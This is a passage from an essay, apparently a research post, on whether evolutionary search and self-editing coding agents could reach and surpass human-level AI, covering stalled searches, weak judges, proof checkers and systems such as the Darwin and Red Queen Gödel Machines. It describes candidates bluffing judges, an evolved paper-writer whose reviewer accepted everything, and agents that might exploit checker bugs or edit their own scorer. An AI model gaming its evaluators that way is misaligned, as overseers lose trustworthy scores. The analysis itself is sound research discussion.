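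In one sense this is the opposite of stalling, because there is always a further improvement to find. Kaznatcheev (2019), in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, argues that this difficulty "enables open-ended evolution on finite landscapes". But the improvements can be too small to matter. If it takes 2⁵⁰ steps to get from the lowest score to the highest, the average step adds less than a quadrillionth of the difference. An engineer watching the score could easily think it had stalled, and for practical purposes it would have.

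Nobody knows how common these landscapes are in nature. Kaznatcheev notes that the bacteria's long improvement in a constant environment suggests they did not quickly find a peak, but they may instead have moved from one easily reached peak to another. How easily a peak can be reached depends heavily on how genes interact. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) shows that if the interactions that can turn a good mutation into a bad one form a tree, with no closed loops, then every uphill climb reaches a peak in a small number of steps. Engineers have some control over these interactions because they decide how to build candidates from parts. But a design that makes a peak easy to reach also ends the search sooner.

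### Why nobody evolves software from scratch

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks the record of artificial evolution counts against the whole project. In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018), he surveys the field's best results and finds no case in which evolution produced non-trivial software from scratch without human help. He counts a program as non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it, and as evolved from scratch if the search doesn't start from an existing version of it.

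One of Yampolskiy's examples is AI Programmer, a system whose developers said it could generate complete programs. It took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi", and the code still contained stray characters with errors such as unmatched brackets. A program to print "I love all humans" took 6,057,200 generations. Yampolskiy also observes that if longer runs kept producing interesting results, scientists would keep them going forever. Lenski's successors have a reason to continue their experiment with bacteria, but Yampolskiy found no comparable computer experiment.

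He considers several explanations, including incompetent programmers, worlds that are too simple, and a mistake in Darwin's theory, which he says we should accept only after ruling out everything else. He settles on computational difficulty. Working programs are scattered through an enormous space of possible programs, and changing one symbol often breaks a program completely, so a program's score gives the search little direction. Nature also used far more computation than anyone has had available.

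This is good evidence about the methods people had tried by 2018, but weaker evidence that evolution can't produce complex software at all, because the shortage of computation alone could explain the failures. He also leaves out cost when he infers that scientists would run successful searches forever. If progress follows a power law, a run might still be improving when it is no longer worth paying for.

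Systems such as AlphaEvolve have since found programs that would take an expert far more than an hour to write, so evolution now helps produce non-trivial software. They don't meet Yampolskiy's challenge, because a person supplies the first program and the language model that writes the variations has learned from human code. He predicted something close to this when he wrote that evolved software would more likely be a product of artificial general intelligence than its cause. He expected the intelligence to be used in the fitness test, but these systems use it mainly to write the variations.

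Evolving systems that use language models still stall. Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Organon* that a strategy that brings quick early gains often concentrates the search on one narrow family of programs, and then progress stops. In their system, also called Organon, a language model agent reviews the search history and changes how the search chooses parents, produces variations and keeps records. On each of ten difficult optimization problems, Organon's best score within a limited number of attempts was higher than those of the competing search systems. Its average score was 20.5 percent higher than that of EvoX, which can change only certain parts of its search. This suggests that some stalls come from the search strategy and that a machine can correct them. But the scoring rule and the number of attempts were fixed, so the experiment could not show whether the improvement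 would have continued.

### Ways to keep a search moving

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed to remedy this by no longer rewarding progress toward the goal. Their method, novelty search, scores a candidate by how much its behaviour differs from that of earlier candidates. In a 2011 paper they tested it on simulated robots in a hard maze where the most direct route toward the exit led into dead ends. The search solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs when it selected the robots that finished closest to the exit, and in 39 of 40 when it selected robots that finished in new places.

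The result shows that a goal can itself hold a search back. But a maze has a limited number of places to finish, so a search that keeps trying new ones will eventually reach the exit. In a larger space there may be endless new ways to fail, such as a program printing a different string of nonsense each time. That is new only in a trivial sense, and finding novelty that matters has long been a central problem in the field. Hughes and colleagues suggest using language models to judge what is interesting, because the models have learned about what interests people from a great deal of text.

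A less radical method divides possible behaviours into categories and keeps an archive of the best candidate found in each. A slow but stable walker then doesn't have to compete with a fast one that often falls over, and either can become the ancestor of something better. POET applies this approach to its obstacle courses, and AlphaEvolve's database serves a similar purpose. An archive can help a search get past a local peak, but it can't add behaviours that the simulated world doesn't allow, and people usually choose the categories.

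Changing the environment can also restart progress. *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history* reports that bacteria became 56 percent fitter in 1,000 generations when nitrogen was scarce, a gain that took Lenski's populations at least 20,000 generations. Other bacteria grown in Lenski's medium for 1,000 generations showed no significant gain. In *Conserved rod-to-spherical shape transitions in Escherichia coli through primordial experimental adaptations*, six lineages improved rapidly for about 500 generations in an unfamiliar medium and then mostly levelled off. When the researchers returned them to glucose, their growth rates rose quickly again.

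Researchers measured each of these gains in the environment where the bacteria were then living. Adapting to one environment after another doesn't necessarily produce greater general ability, because a population could lose old adaptations as it gains new ones. An engineer who wants to evolve a general mind would have to keep testing old skills along with new ones.

Jeff Clune, one of POET's developers, combined several of these ideas in a 2019 proposal for "AI-generating algorithms". One search finds the structure of the neural networks, another finds the procedures by which they learn, and a third keeps creating environments for them to learn in. He contrasted this with the usual approach, in which researchers invent the parts of an intelligent machine one at a time and hope to fit them together later. Clune's main reason for optimism is that evolution on Earth produced intelligence, but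 it is uncertain how lucky that was and how much computation it took.

The search for environments addresses stalling most directly. POET could vary only a few features of a walking course. Clune and colleagues have since built systems in which a language model writes new tasks as computer code, which can describe almost any simulated world, and judges whether they are interesting enough to try. This removes POET's fixed limit but may add another, because the model's standard for what is interesting comes from people.

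### A fault of the set-up or of the method?

When an artificial system has stalled completely, there is usually a plausible reason in its set-up. Avida's programs had nine operations to master, POET's first version could generate only a limited range of courses, and AdA had a fixed world and a network of fixed size. POET kept going for longer after its developers gave it more varied terrain, which would be hard to explain if variation and selection always ran out of improvements on their own.

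Evolution itself seems to slow down, at least when the environment stays the same. Lenski's bacteria are real organisms with thousands of genes, and nobody gave them a list of tasks to complete, yet their progress still slowed steadily. Under the power law that describes their fitness, each doubling takes about 1,500 times as many generations as the one before. A search for intelligence need not slow at the same rate, and engineers could remove one cause of the slowdown by letting candidates combine their advantages. The other cause, that improvements help less in a candidate that is already good, would be harder to avoid.

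Life as a whole seems to have escaped this slowdown by creating new opportunities. Plants provided food for herbivores, which in turn became food for predators. Hughes and colleagues cite four conditions that Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley considered necessary for this kind of evolution. Individuals must meet some minimum standard before they can reproduce, and new individuals must create new ways of meeting it. Individuals must also determine how they interact with their world, and the way the system represents them must not limit how complex they can become. Tierra's parasites met the second condition for a time, since each new kind of program created an opportunity for another.

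Nobody has yet built a computer system that keeps improving indefinitely. In 2024 Hughes and colleagues called open-ended, self-improving AI "elusive", although they thought that combining language models with open-ended search might need only a few more steps. They also predicted that models trained only on ever larger collections of existing data would soon plateau. Capabilities have kept rising since then, but this doesn't clearly test the prediction, because developers also added much more reinforcement learning, in which models learn from their own attempts.

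Past stalls are therefore weak evidence that artificial evolution must stop at or below human level. They are stronger evidence that people could not start such a process and leave it alone. POET got past its plateau because its developers noticed what was limiting it and built a larger world, and an unattended search would have to find and remove such limits without help.

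## Who can score a candidate that is better than people?

A richer world or a larger network can remove some of the limits that stall evolving systems, but selection still requires a fitness test that distinguishes better candidates from worse ones. A test built from people's answers or judgments may stop doing this once candidates are about as good as those people, and the fourth premise depends on selection continuing to work at that point.

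Suppose a search scores its candidates on 100 questions, using an answer key written by experts who got five answers wrong. A candidate that answers every question correctly scores 95. One that gives the same answers as the experts, including the five wrong ones, scores 100 and becomes a parent of the next generation. For most of the search, candidates that know more score higher, but a candidate can score above 95 only by repeating at least one of the experts' mistakes.

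A judge who reads each answer can overrule a wrong answer key but may not be able to follow the hardest answers. Suppose two candidates attempt 100 problems and the judge can check only the easiest 70. Both candidates solve those 70. On the other 30, the judge accepts any answer that looks convincing. The better candidate solves 20 of them and leaves ten blank, so it scores 90. The worse candidate solves ten and bluffs convincingly on the other 20, so it scores 100 and the search selects it for breeding. If the better candidate bluffed equally well on its remaining ten, both would score 100 and the search would choose between them at random.

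A judge doesn't have to be as capable as the candidates, though. Someone who picks the better of two candidates only 55 percent of the time is almost useless for a single comparison, but the majority verdict of 100 independent comparisons is right about 84 percent of the time, and that of 400 about 98 percent. Selection can therefore work with a weak judge, but it needs many more comparisons. Extra comparisons don't help if the judge does no better than chance, or if the same trick fools every member of a panel.

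Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) found in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* that AI judges can quickly reach this kind of ceiling. In one of their experiments, a program that writes scientific papers evolved under a fixed AI reviewer. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers used for scoring, so a better program could not have scored any higher. Human reviewers had accepted only half of the real papers in the same dataset.

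### Outcomes that check themselves

Natural selection works without a judge whose ability the candidates could exceed. It depends on whether an animal leaves offspring, and nobody has to understand why it does. Some intellectual work is similar, because a rule or a machine can determine whether an attempt succeeded. For example, a person can recognize that a chess program has delivered checkmate even if they could never have found the winning move.

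Mathematics offers the strictest check. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. A small program at its core, called the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. Checking steps this way takes no insight, so it works just as well on an argument that no person has understood.

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls it "arguably the most famous open problem in all of mathematics". The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. There was no paper for people to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann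 Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

It took the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library a day to certify the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it for the library.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
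4. Several independently written checkers accept the proof.

Only the first of these needed mathematical judgment, and it concerned the question, not the argument. Understanding is coming much more slowly. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page working guide dated two days after the release, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements and proves none of them outright. Anthropic staff and Claude soon cut the formal proof to about 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein's computers verified that version with six different kernels in about five hours.

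Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to one of its models. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27 percent. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the results was "complete science fiction". Lean certificates covered 42 percent of the problems. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

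These results show that a test can still distinguish right answers from wrong ones well beyond what people had achieved. They are not evidence that evolution could produce a system able to do the mathematics, because they came from language models that had learned mainly through gradient training on human work. Roman Sauer, a contributor to Proofs and Prompts, recognized one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. Alpöge's proof took months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance, and Torres cites a number theorist's remark that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

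### A proof checker as a fitness test

A proof checker can only pass or fail an attempt at a single hard problem, so every candidate that fails gets the same score, however close it came. Testing candidates on a large collection of problems allows partial credit. If one candidate solves 372 of 4,000 problems and another solves 400, the second ranks higher, and the scorekeeper doesn't need to be able to solve any of the problems.

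Such a test would be expensive. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each of OpenAI's results took between $100 and $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, scoring one candidate on all 4,000 problems would cost between $400,000 and $4 million. An engineer would use a sample, but it would have to include problems near the limit of what the candidates can do, and those take the most work.

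A proof checker also can't determine what is worth proving. It would certify a billion correct sums as readily as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a search that counted theorems would produce mostly trivial ones. OpenAI's model worked on problems that people already thought worth solving. One of its results is a method for computing the Fourier transform, an operation used throughout science and engineering. The method improves on the usual one so slightly that Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, doesn't expect anyone to use it soon. He still values such work because mathematicians who understood the new ideas could apply them elsewhere, but a proof checker can't measure that potential.

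The checker also has to be sound, because selection would favour candidates that benefited from a flaw, as it did in digital evolution. AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being told to. He responded by writing a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, and the Lean community used this checker on the Riemann hypothesis.

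Most software has much looser tests, which run a program on a limited number of cases, so it may still fail on others. To test a program better than any that people could write, someone would also have to know whether its output is correct. That is easy for sorting, where anyone can see whether a list is in order, but hard for a forecast of next year's economy.

### Letting the candidates test one another

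If candidates play a game against each other, the test gets harder as they improve. The two best players can test each other, so scoring them doesn't require a human opponent. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became far better than any person at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, though it learned through gradient descent instead of mutation.

However, a win only shows how a candidate compares with its opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that always plays rock loses to one that plays paper, which loses to scissors, which loses to rock. Every new champion beats the last one, but after three rounds the population is back where it began. Real games can contain similar cycles. The usual remedy is to keep old champions and make each newcomer play all of them, but after a thousand generations each newcomer has to play a thousand opponents, which takes time.

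Competition also selects only for what the game rewards, as it did with Lenski's bacteria. A population of chess players could keep improving forever without learning anything about medicine.

Outside games, candidates can generate problems for one another whose answers a computer can check, so the difficulty can rise without a human examiner. Iacob and colleagues list several recent systems in which one language model generates increasingly hard problems and another attempts to solve them. They also list one in which a program that writes code develops alongside a program that writes tests for that code.

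Without such a check, a competition still needs a judge. Genewein and colleagues mention systems that hold tournaments between hypotheses about new medical uses for existing drugs. The tournament's rules can't establish that a drug works, so until someone tests it in a laboratory or on patients, the winner is only the hypothesis that looked best. Rivals can still make the judge's work easier, because a judge who would never have found a mistake in a long argument may be able to confirm it once a rival points to the line.

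### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

Another possibility is to improve the judges along with the candidates. The Red Queen Gödel Machine is named partly after the Red Queen hypothesis, which the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed in 1973. It holds that each species must adapt to competitors that are evolving too. The name also refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement.

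The search keeps an archive of workspaces. Each contains the code and instructions for several agents that run on a language model, including some that do the task and some that judge the results. Another agent in the workspace edits them to make new versions, while the language model's own weights stay the same. Changing the judges in the middle of a search would normally make old and new scores impossible to compare, so Iacob and colleagues divide the search into epochs:

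1. During an epoch, one frozen judge grades all the candidates.
2. Meanwhile, new versions of the judge take a separate test on examples whose correct verdict is already known. These may be human decisions about papers, human grades for proofs, or the results of running code.
3. At the end of the epoch, the judge that did best on the known examples takes over. On a tie, the old judge stays.
4. If the judge changes, the search erases every score that the old one influenced. Later evaluations score those candidates again as the search returns to them.

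Iacob and colleagues guard against lucky judges by comparing cautious estimates of accuracy instead of raw scores. If a judge has been right S times and wrong F times, its rating is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, which is an accuracy it probably exceeds. A judge with nine correct verdicts out of ten is rated about 64 percent. One with 80 out of 100 is rated about 73 percent and ranks higher because its score is based on much more evidence.

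The main experiment used DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks with tests that run the finished code. The coding agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In the co-evolving search, an AI code reviewer supplemented the tests by grading every piece of work, and the reviewer evolved too. The comparison search kept its evaluation fixed. The table shows the share of held-out tasks each coder solved at three settings for how long the model reasons. Neither search had used these tasks.

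| Coder | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in a standard set-up | 68.8% | 76.8% | 83.0% |
| Best from the fixed-judge search | 75.0% | 78.6% | 82.1% |
| Best from the co-evolving search | 82.1% | 85.7% | 85.7% |

The main result is the comparison at low effort, because both searches ran their coders at that setting. There were only 28 held-out tasks, of which the co-evolved coder solved 23 (82.1 percent) and the other search's coder solved 21 (75.0 percent). At high effort the difference was one task. On a second benchmark, with 166 held-out tasks, the co-evolved coder solved about three more than the other.

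The fixed-judge search generated its best coder after 17 percent of its computation and did not improve on it in the rest of the run. The co-evolving search generated a better coder, but it too had produced its best within about the first fifth of its computation. Better judges may have raised the level at which the search stopped improving without preventing it from stopping early.

It isn't clear that better judges were responsible. The search used eight different reviewers. Before the last one, every reviewer for which Iacob and colleagues give figures accepted 82 to 100 percent of the code that failed its tests, so their verdicts gave the search almost no guidance. The last accepted only 21 percent of failing code, but it also rejected most of the code that worked, and the search had produced the winning coder before this reviewer took over. A more likely explanation is that work on the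 reviewer helped the coder directly. Of the accepted code changes, 83 percent either altered both agents at once or affected parts they shared. For example, the first step toward the winning coder rebuilt the reviewer and gave the coder new instructions in the same edit.

### What the judges learn from

In this system, a new judge replaces the current one only if it gets more of the known examples right. With N examples and exact comparisons, the judge can therefore change at most N times. The coding experiment had 114 such examples. Once a judge gets every example right, it can't improve further unless someone supplies more.

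Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or biased set of examples lets the judges drift, while a good one "confines them to its own decision boundary". A judge that learned from human decisions about papers can at best reproduce those decisions, including the bad ones. The coding examples are less restrictive because their labels come from running the code. Engineers could add harder tasks, and the labels would still be right even if no person could have written the solution. The judges therefore have the most room to improve on tasks whose results can already be checked automatically.

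Iacob and colleagues tried to get past the human examples by adding a second source of pressure. When a new paper reviewer took over, the AI-written papers that its predecessor had accepted became extra test items, and later reviewers earned credit for rejecting them. The score for a reviewer was

½ × (good human papers accepted) + ¼ × (weak human papers rejected) + ¼ × (those AI papers rejected),

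with each term a proportion. This corrected a real bias. The reviewer from the fixed-judge search had accepted 45 percent of human papers and between 64 and 86 percent of the evolved writers' papers. The new one accepted about 30 percent of each, although its agreement with the human decisions was lower, at 80 percent compared with 88.

The correction rewards a reviewer for rejecting those AI papers whatever their quality, which is awkward for a search meant to surpass human level. If a writer one day produced papers better than any human's, and the current reviewer accepted them, the next reviewer would be rewarded for rejecting them.

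A panel of four AI reviewers also accepted more papers from the evolved writers than from those produced by the fixed-judge search, at average rates of 40.5 percent and 21.8 percent. But no human expert read the papers, and the AI reviewers disagreed widely. One accepted 86 percent of the best writer's papers and another accepted 5 percent.

In a similar experiment with olympiad mathematics, the evolved prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, while a system that people had designed for such problems averaged 4.07. One of the three AI graders had evolved alongside the prover. Without that grader's marks, the evolved prover scored 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08. The differences are small and come from only twenty problems, but losing the lead is what one would expect if a candidate partly adapts to the grader it evolved with.

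### Slow results and open questions

Much of what people want from a very intelligent machine can't be checked quickly. A new drug, for example, needs clinical trials, which take years. If each trial took three years, a ten-year search could complete only three generations. Test time already limits the evolution of simulated brains, and the problem is worse here because faster chips don't speed up patients' recovery.

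Instead of waiting for a slow outcome, an engineer can score candidates on a quick measure that usually goes with it, but selection will then favor candidates that score well without achieving the outcome. Even without selection, a good score can be misleading. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals.

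Other tasks have no agreed answer even after years. People disagree about which research questions are important, whether a law is just and what makes a history book good. A search could use the average opinion as its score, but then a candidate with an unusual but better view would lose to one that repeated the average.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep rising quickly, but when they first tested whether AI agents could carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. The experts could see what was wrong, so their verdicts could in principle guide a search for some time yet. The obstacle for now is how much of their attention that would take. Human judgment would begin to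 limit the search only when the papers became as good as the reviewers' own.

Perhaps nobody has to score open-ended work directly. Natural selection never tested our ancestors on number theory, yet it produced brains that could do it. A search that scored only proofs, programs and games might likewise produce a mind that was also good at medicine and politics. In another experiment by Iacob and colleagues, agents wrote the scoring rules for training a simulated four-legged robot. The search scored them on teaching the robot to walk, and the researchers then tested them on teaching it to jump, which the search had not scored. When obstacles gradually made the walking task harder, all five runs produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of five without obstacles.

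Jumping is much closer to walking than politics is to number theory. Language model developers are in effect already testing whether skills transfer between such distant tasks, since they use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and hope the skills will spread. If the skills spread easily, the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe should be closing, but they think it is widening. Their evidence on research ability comes from a first round of tests, which they plan to repeat with newer models.

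## When the evolved system takes over the search

People extended their mental abilities by inventing writing, mathematics and computers, although their brains had hardly grown for several hundred thousand years. A machine that evolved to human level might do something similar by learning, rewriting itself or designing a successor. The evolutionary search would then only have to reach human level, and whether it could go further would matter less.

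### Finished minds and learners

A search could evolve either a finished mind, which already knows medicine and law when switched on, or a learner, which starts with little knowledge and gets the rest from experience. Natural selection produced learners. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, points out that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, has more than 100 trillion connections between neurons. He concludes that even if each connection stores very little, people must learn almost everything they know during their lives.

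Byrnes distinguishes an outer loop from the inner algorithm that it edits over time. When a programmer trains a neural network to play Pac-Man, the training procedure is the outer loop and the trained player is the inner algorithm. In human evolution, natural selection was the outer loop and the brain was the inner algorithm. The Pac-Man player has usually stopped learning by the time anyone uses it, but a brain keeps learning throughout its life without further editing by natural selection.

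Evolving a system that can learn leaves less to search for, since the system's design fits in a genome. But each test takes longer, because the candidate has to learn before anyone can judge it.

### Will programmers write the learner themselves?

Byrnes expects human-level AI to be a system that learns, but he doubts that a search will design its learning algorithm. He thinks programmers will write it. He compares their source code to the genome, training to what a person learns in life, and the trained system to an adult. In this comparison, programmers do the design work that evolution did for humans.

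He argues that automated search works best on algorithms that take little computation to run and are too complicated for people to write. A program that recognizes trucks, for example, can run thousands of times a second and needs many details about their shapes and colours. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can run for weeks on a supercomputer and rest on a few general principles, such as that things seen before are likely to turn up again. People invented all the well-known learning algorithms.

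The search would also be slow, because each candidate would have to build an understanding of the world from scratch before the outer loop could score it. Byrnes expects that to take at least weeks or months. If each round took a month, a ten-year project would have time for 120. He thinks that might be enough to adjust some settings in a human design, but not to invent a design no programmer would have thought of. He also expects programmers to lose patience, inspect each result and make the next change themselves.

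An evolved learner might also run slowly. A search over large neural networks could find one that has reinvented sorting, but the network would sort by multiplying tables of numbers. A programmer who knew what the network was doing could use the chip's much faster ways to sort. Byrnes thinks the evolved version could be many orders of magnitude slower than the programmer's.

Several readers disagreed in the comments on Byrnes's essay. One cited a 2021 study by Co-Reyes and colleagues, in which an evolutionary search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which a program learns from the difference between successive predictions. Byrnes answered that the search had only chosen a formula, containing at most 104 bits of information by his count, for use in what were probably thousands of lines of human-written code. The researchers had also deliberately included the known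 method among the options. Another reader thought Byrnes exaggerated the loss of speed, and expected a well-chosen network design to run almost any useful algorithm with much less than a tenfold slowdown.

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is a harder case for Byrnes. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, using a procedure that training had found and nobody had written. Byrnes replied that GPT-3 could not keep extending its knowledge without more training, so it lacked the kind of learning he meant. GPT-3's kind of learning has since gone much further, and 2026 models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. But people wrote the outer loop that produced these models, and it used gradients, which supply billions of slopes from each trial. Byrnes's objection is still strong against a search that gets only one score from a month-long test.

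### Why culture outran genes

Once human brains were good enough, people's abilities grew far faster than their genes changed. Some AI researchers expect something similar in machines and call it a "sharp left turn". Training would slowly improve a model until something inside it began to improve much faster than training could, and the model's abilities would then jump.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human jump had a cause that AI training doesn't share. Most animals pass on their genes but almost nothing they have learned. A brain that made two small updates a second would make about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the genome once. Culture let people pass some of this learning on. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast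 as genetic evolution.

These figures are guesses, and they give an update to a brain the same weight as an update to a genome. But even if the ratio is a thousand times too high, culture would still be about a hundred times as fast.

On this account, culture let humans keep an enormous amount of learning that had previously been lost. AI developers have no similar gain to make, according to Pope, because they spend most of their computing on training one large model and keep what it learns. He grants that they usually train each new model from scratch, but argues that each one uses so much more computing than the last that reusing the old work would not produce a comparable jump. He still thinks AI could improve very quickly in other ways, if AIs contribute to AI research or look for data that would teach them useful skills.

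His reply works well for gradient training but not for a search that evolves learners from scratch. Such a search would let each candidate learn for a simulated childhood, record one score and delete the candidate, losing most of what it had learned, much as happened in nature. Pope writes that a process like this "would necessarily experience a sharp left turn" once learners could build on their predecessors' progress. The engineers could avoid the waste by letting candidates leave notes or training data for their successors from the start. The benefit would then arrive gradually, but in both cases most of the later improvement would come from learning instead of selection.

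### What the winner could do

Suppose a ten-year search with month-long tests produces a machine at human level. The search needed hardware that could run about ten thousand candidates at 300 times human speed, and the same hardware could now run ten thousand copies of that machine. In the month that another generation would take, the copies could do about 250,000 person-years of thinking.

Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual tasks could design a better machine, since designing machines is one of those tasks, and that the better machine could design a better one still. If he is right, it matters much less whether evolution is what Chalmers calls an extendible method, because the machines would be designing their own successors.

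However, the builders presumably turned to evolution because nobody knew how to design a mind, and a machine that only matches their intelligence would not know at first either. It might understand its own workings no better than people understand their brains.

The evolved system would still have advantages over a neuroscientist. It could copy itself, change one part of the copy, observe the effect and undo the change. It could also start with easier work than designing a mind, such as writing better tests, building richer simulated worlds or proposing more promising mutations. Human engineers had to do this work whenever an artificial system stalled, and ten thousand fast copies could do much more of it.

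The machines would still need to know which of two successors was better. The problem of scoring candidates beyond human level therefore remains in Good's argument, though the machines may be better at solving it. They would also need to run experiments, however fast they could think, and each successor would take time and computing to train and test.

### Agents that edit their own code

Researchers have built small systems in which the candidates do part of the searching. Each candidate is a coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that gives the model tools and instructions. The agent can edit that code but not the model.

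The proof that a Gödel machine needs before it rewrites itself is rarely available in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts from one simple agent and builds up an archive:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
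3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. In a separate run, the share solved on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and started making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best. The improvements also helped a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19 percent of SWE-bench tasks with the original code and 59.5 percent with the evolved code.

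When the original agent made all the edits instead, progress soon tapered off. This suggests that the evolved agents had become better at improving agents as well as at ordinary programming. The archive also helped, because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their own parents, and a search that kept only the best agent so far would have discarded them.

An agent's score turns out to be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, as Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found. Their system judges a potential parent by its whole family. If the agent and all its descendants have S successes and F failures between them, the system draws a random number from the distribution

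Beta(κ(1 + S), κ(1 + F)),

where κ controls how much the draws vary, and it breeds from the agent with the highest draw. Suppose agent A has solved 12 of 20 tasks and agent B only 10 of 20, but A's family has solved 40 of 100 and B's family 70 of 100. A system that went by individual scores would favour A. With κ set to 1, the draws average about 0.40 for A and 0.70 for B, so B nearly always wins. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) gives this system's result as 56.7 percent on 60 SWE-bench tasks, though with a different language model from the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

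Better evidence for each edit also helps. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), before an agent changes its code, it can compare its attempts at two tasks, or compare its failure at one task with another agent's attempt at the same task. With the language model unchanged, the score on Polyglot rose from 50.8 to 93.3 percent, which leaves little room to measure further improvement on Polyglot.

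### Improving the improver

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that decides what an agent should change next, and the agents could not alter it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure, the improver, part of the code each agent can rewrite. They then ran the system on tasks other than programming, where getting better at the task does not automatically make an agent better at editing itself.

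In one task, the agents predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Their accuracy rose from zero to 71 percent, compared with 63 percent for a human-designed AI reviewer. The starting agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format.

The agents also invented ways to pass on what they had learned. Some wrote software to track which changes had helped, and others kept notes for later generations. In one note, an agent wrote that the latest change to the paper reviewer had gone too far and explained how to correct it. This resembles what Pope says culture did for people, because later agents could build on lessons as well as inherited code.

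Zhang and colleagues tested whether the improver itself had got better. They took agents that had evolved on paper reviewing and robot training and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They kept the improver fixed for 50 rounds and measured the gain in accuracy. The table gives the median of five runs.

| What the new run inherited | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
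|---|---|
| Neither part | 0 |
| Evolved code for doing tasks | 10 |
| Evolved improver | 62 |
| Both | 63 |

The evolved improver accounted for nearly all the benefit, so the system had learned something general about improving agents. Again, some of the gain came from learning the right answer format.

The results were less encouraging in a longer experiment, where the improver could keep changing for 200 rounds. Runs that inherited evolved agents reached 64 percent and runs that started from scratch reached 61 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The inherited agents provided a head start, but the other runs almost caught up. If improvements to the improver had compounded strongly, the gap should have widened. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

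### What the agents cannot change

None of these agents improved the language model they ran on. In the main *Hyperagents* experiments, people also kept the tasks, the scoring and the way the system chose parents fixed. Organon, which changes its own search strategy, can even correct faults in how it revises itself, but Ahmed and colleagues kept the official scorer and the number of attempts fixed. In the coding version of Iacob and colleagues' Red Queen Gödel Machine, an agent can edit its own loop but not the scoring software.

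There are good reasons for these restrictions. An agent that could edit its own scorer might just give itself a perfect score, and training a new language model for every candidate would be very expensive. But a fixed model probably limits how much the agents can improve. Better tools let a model use more of its ability, but once the model is using nearly all of that ability, further changes to the tools can't help much.

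Building agents is also harder than the best results suggest. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) tested whether AI agents could develop other agents on their own. Only 5 of 39 configurations beat the average of human-built agents, and four of the five used Anthropic's Claude models. On SWE-bench, none fully surpassed the human-built agents.

### Companies that want to close the loop

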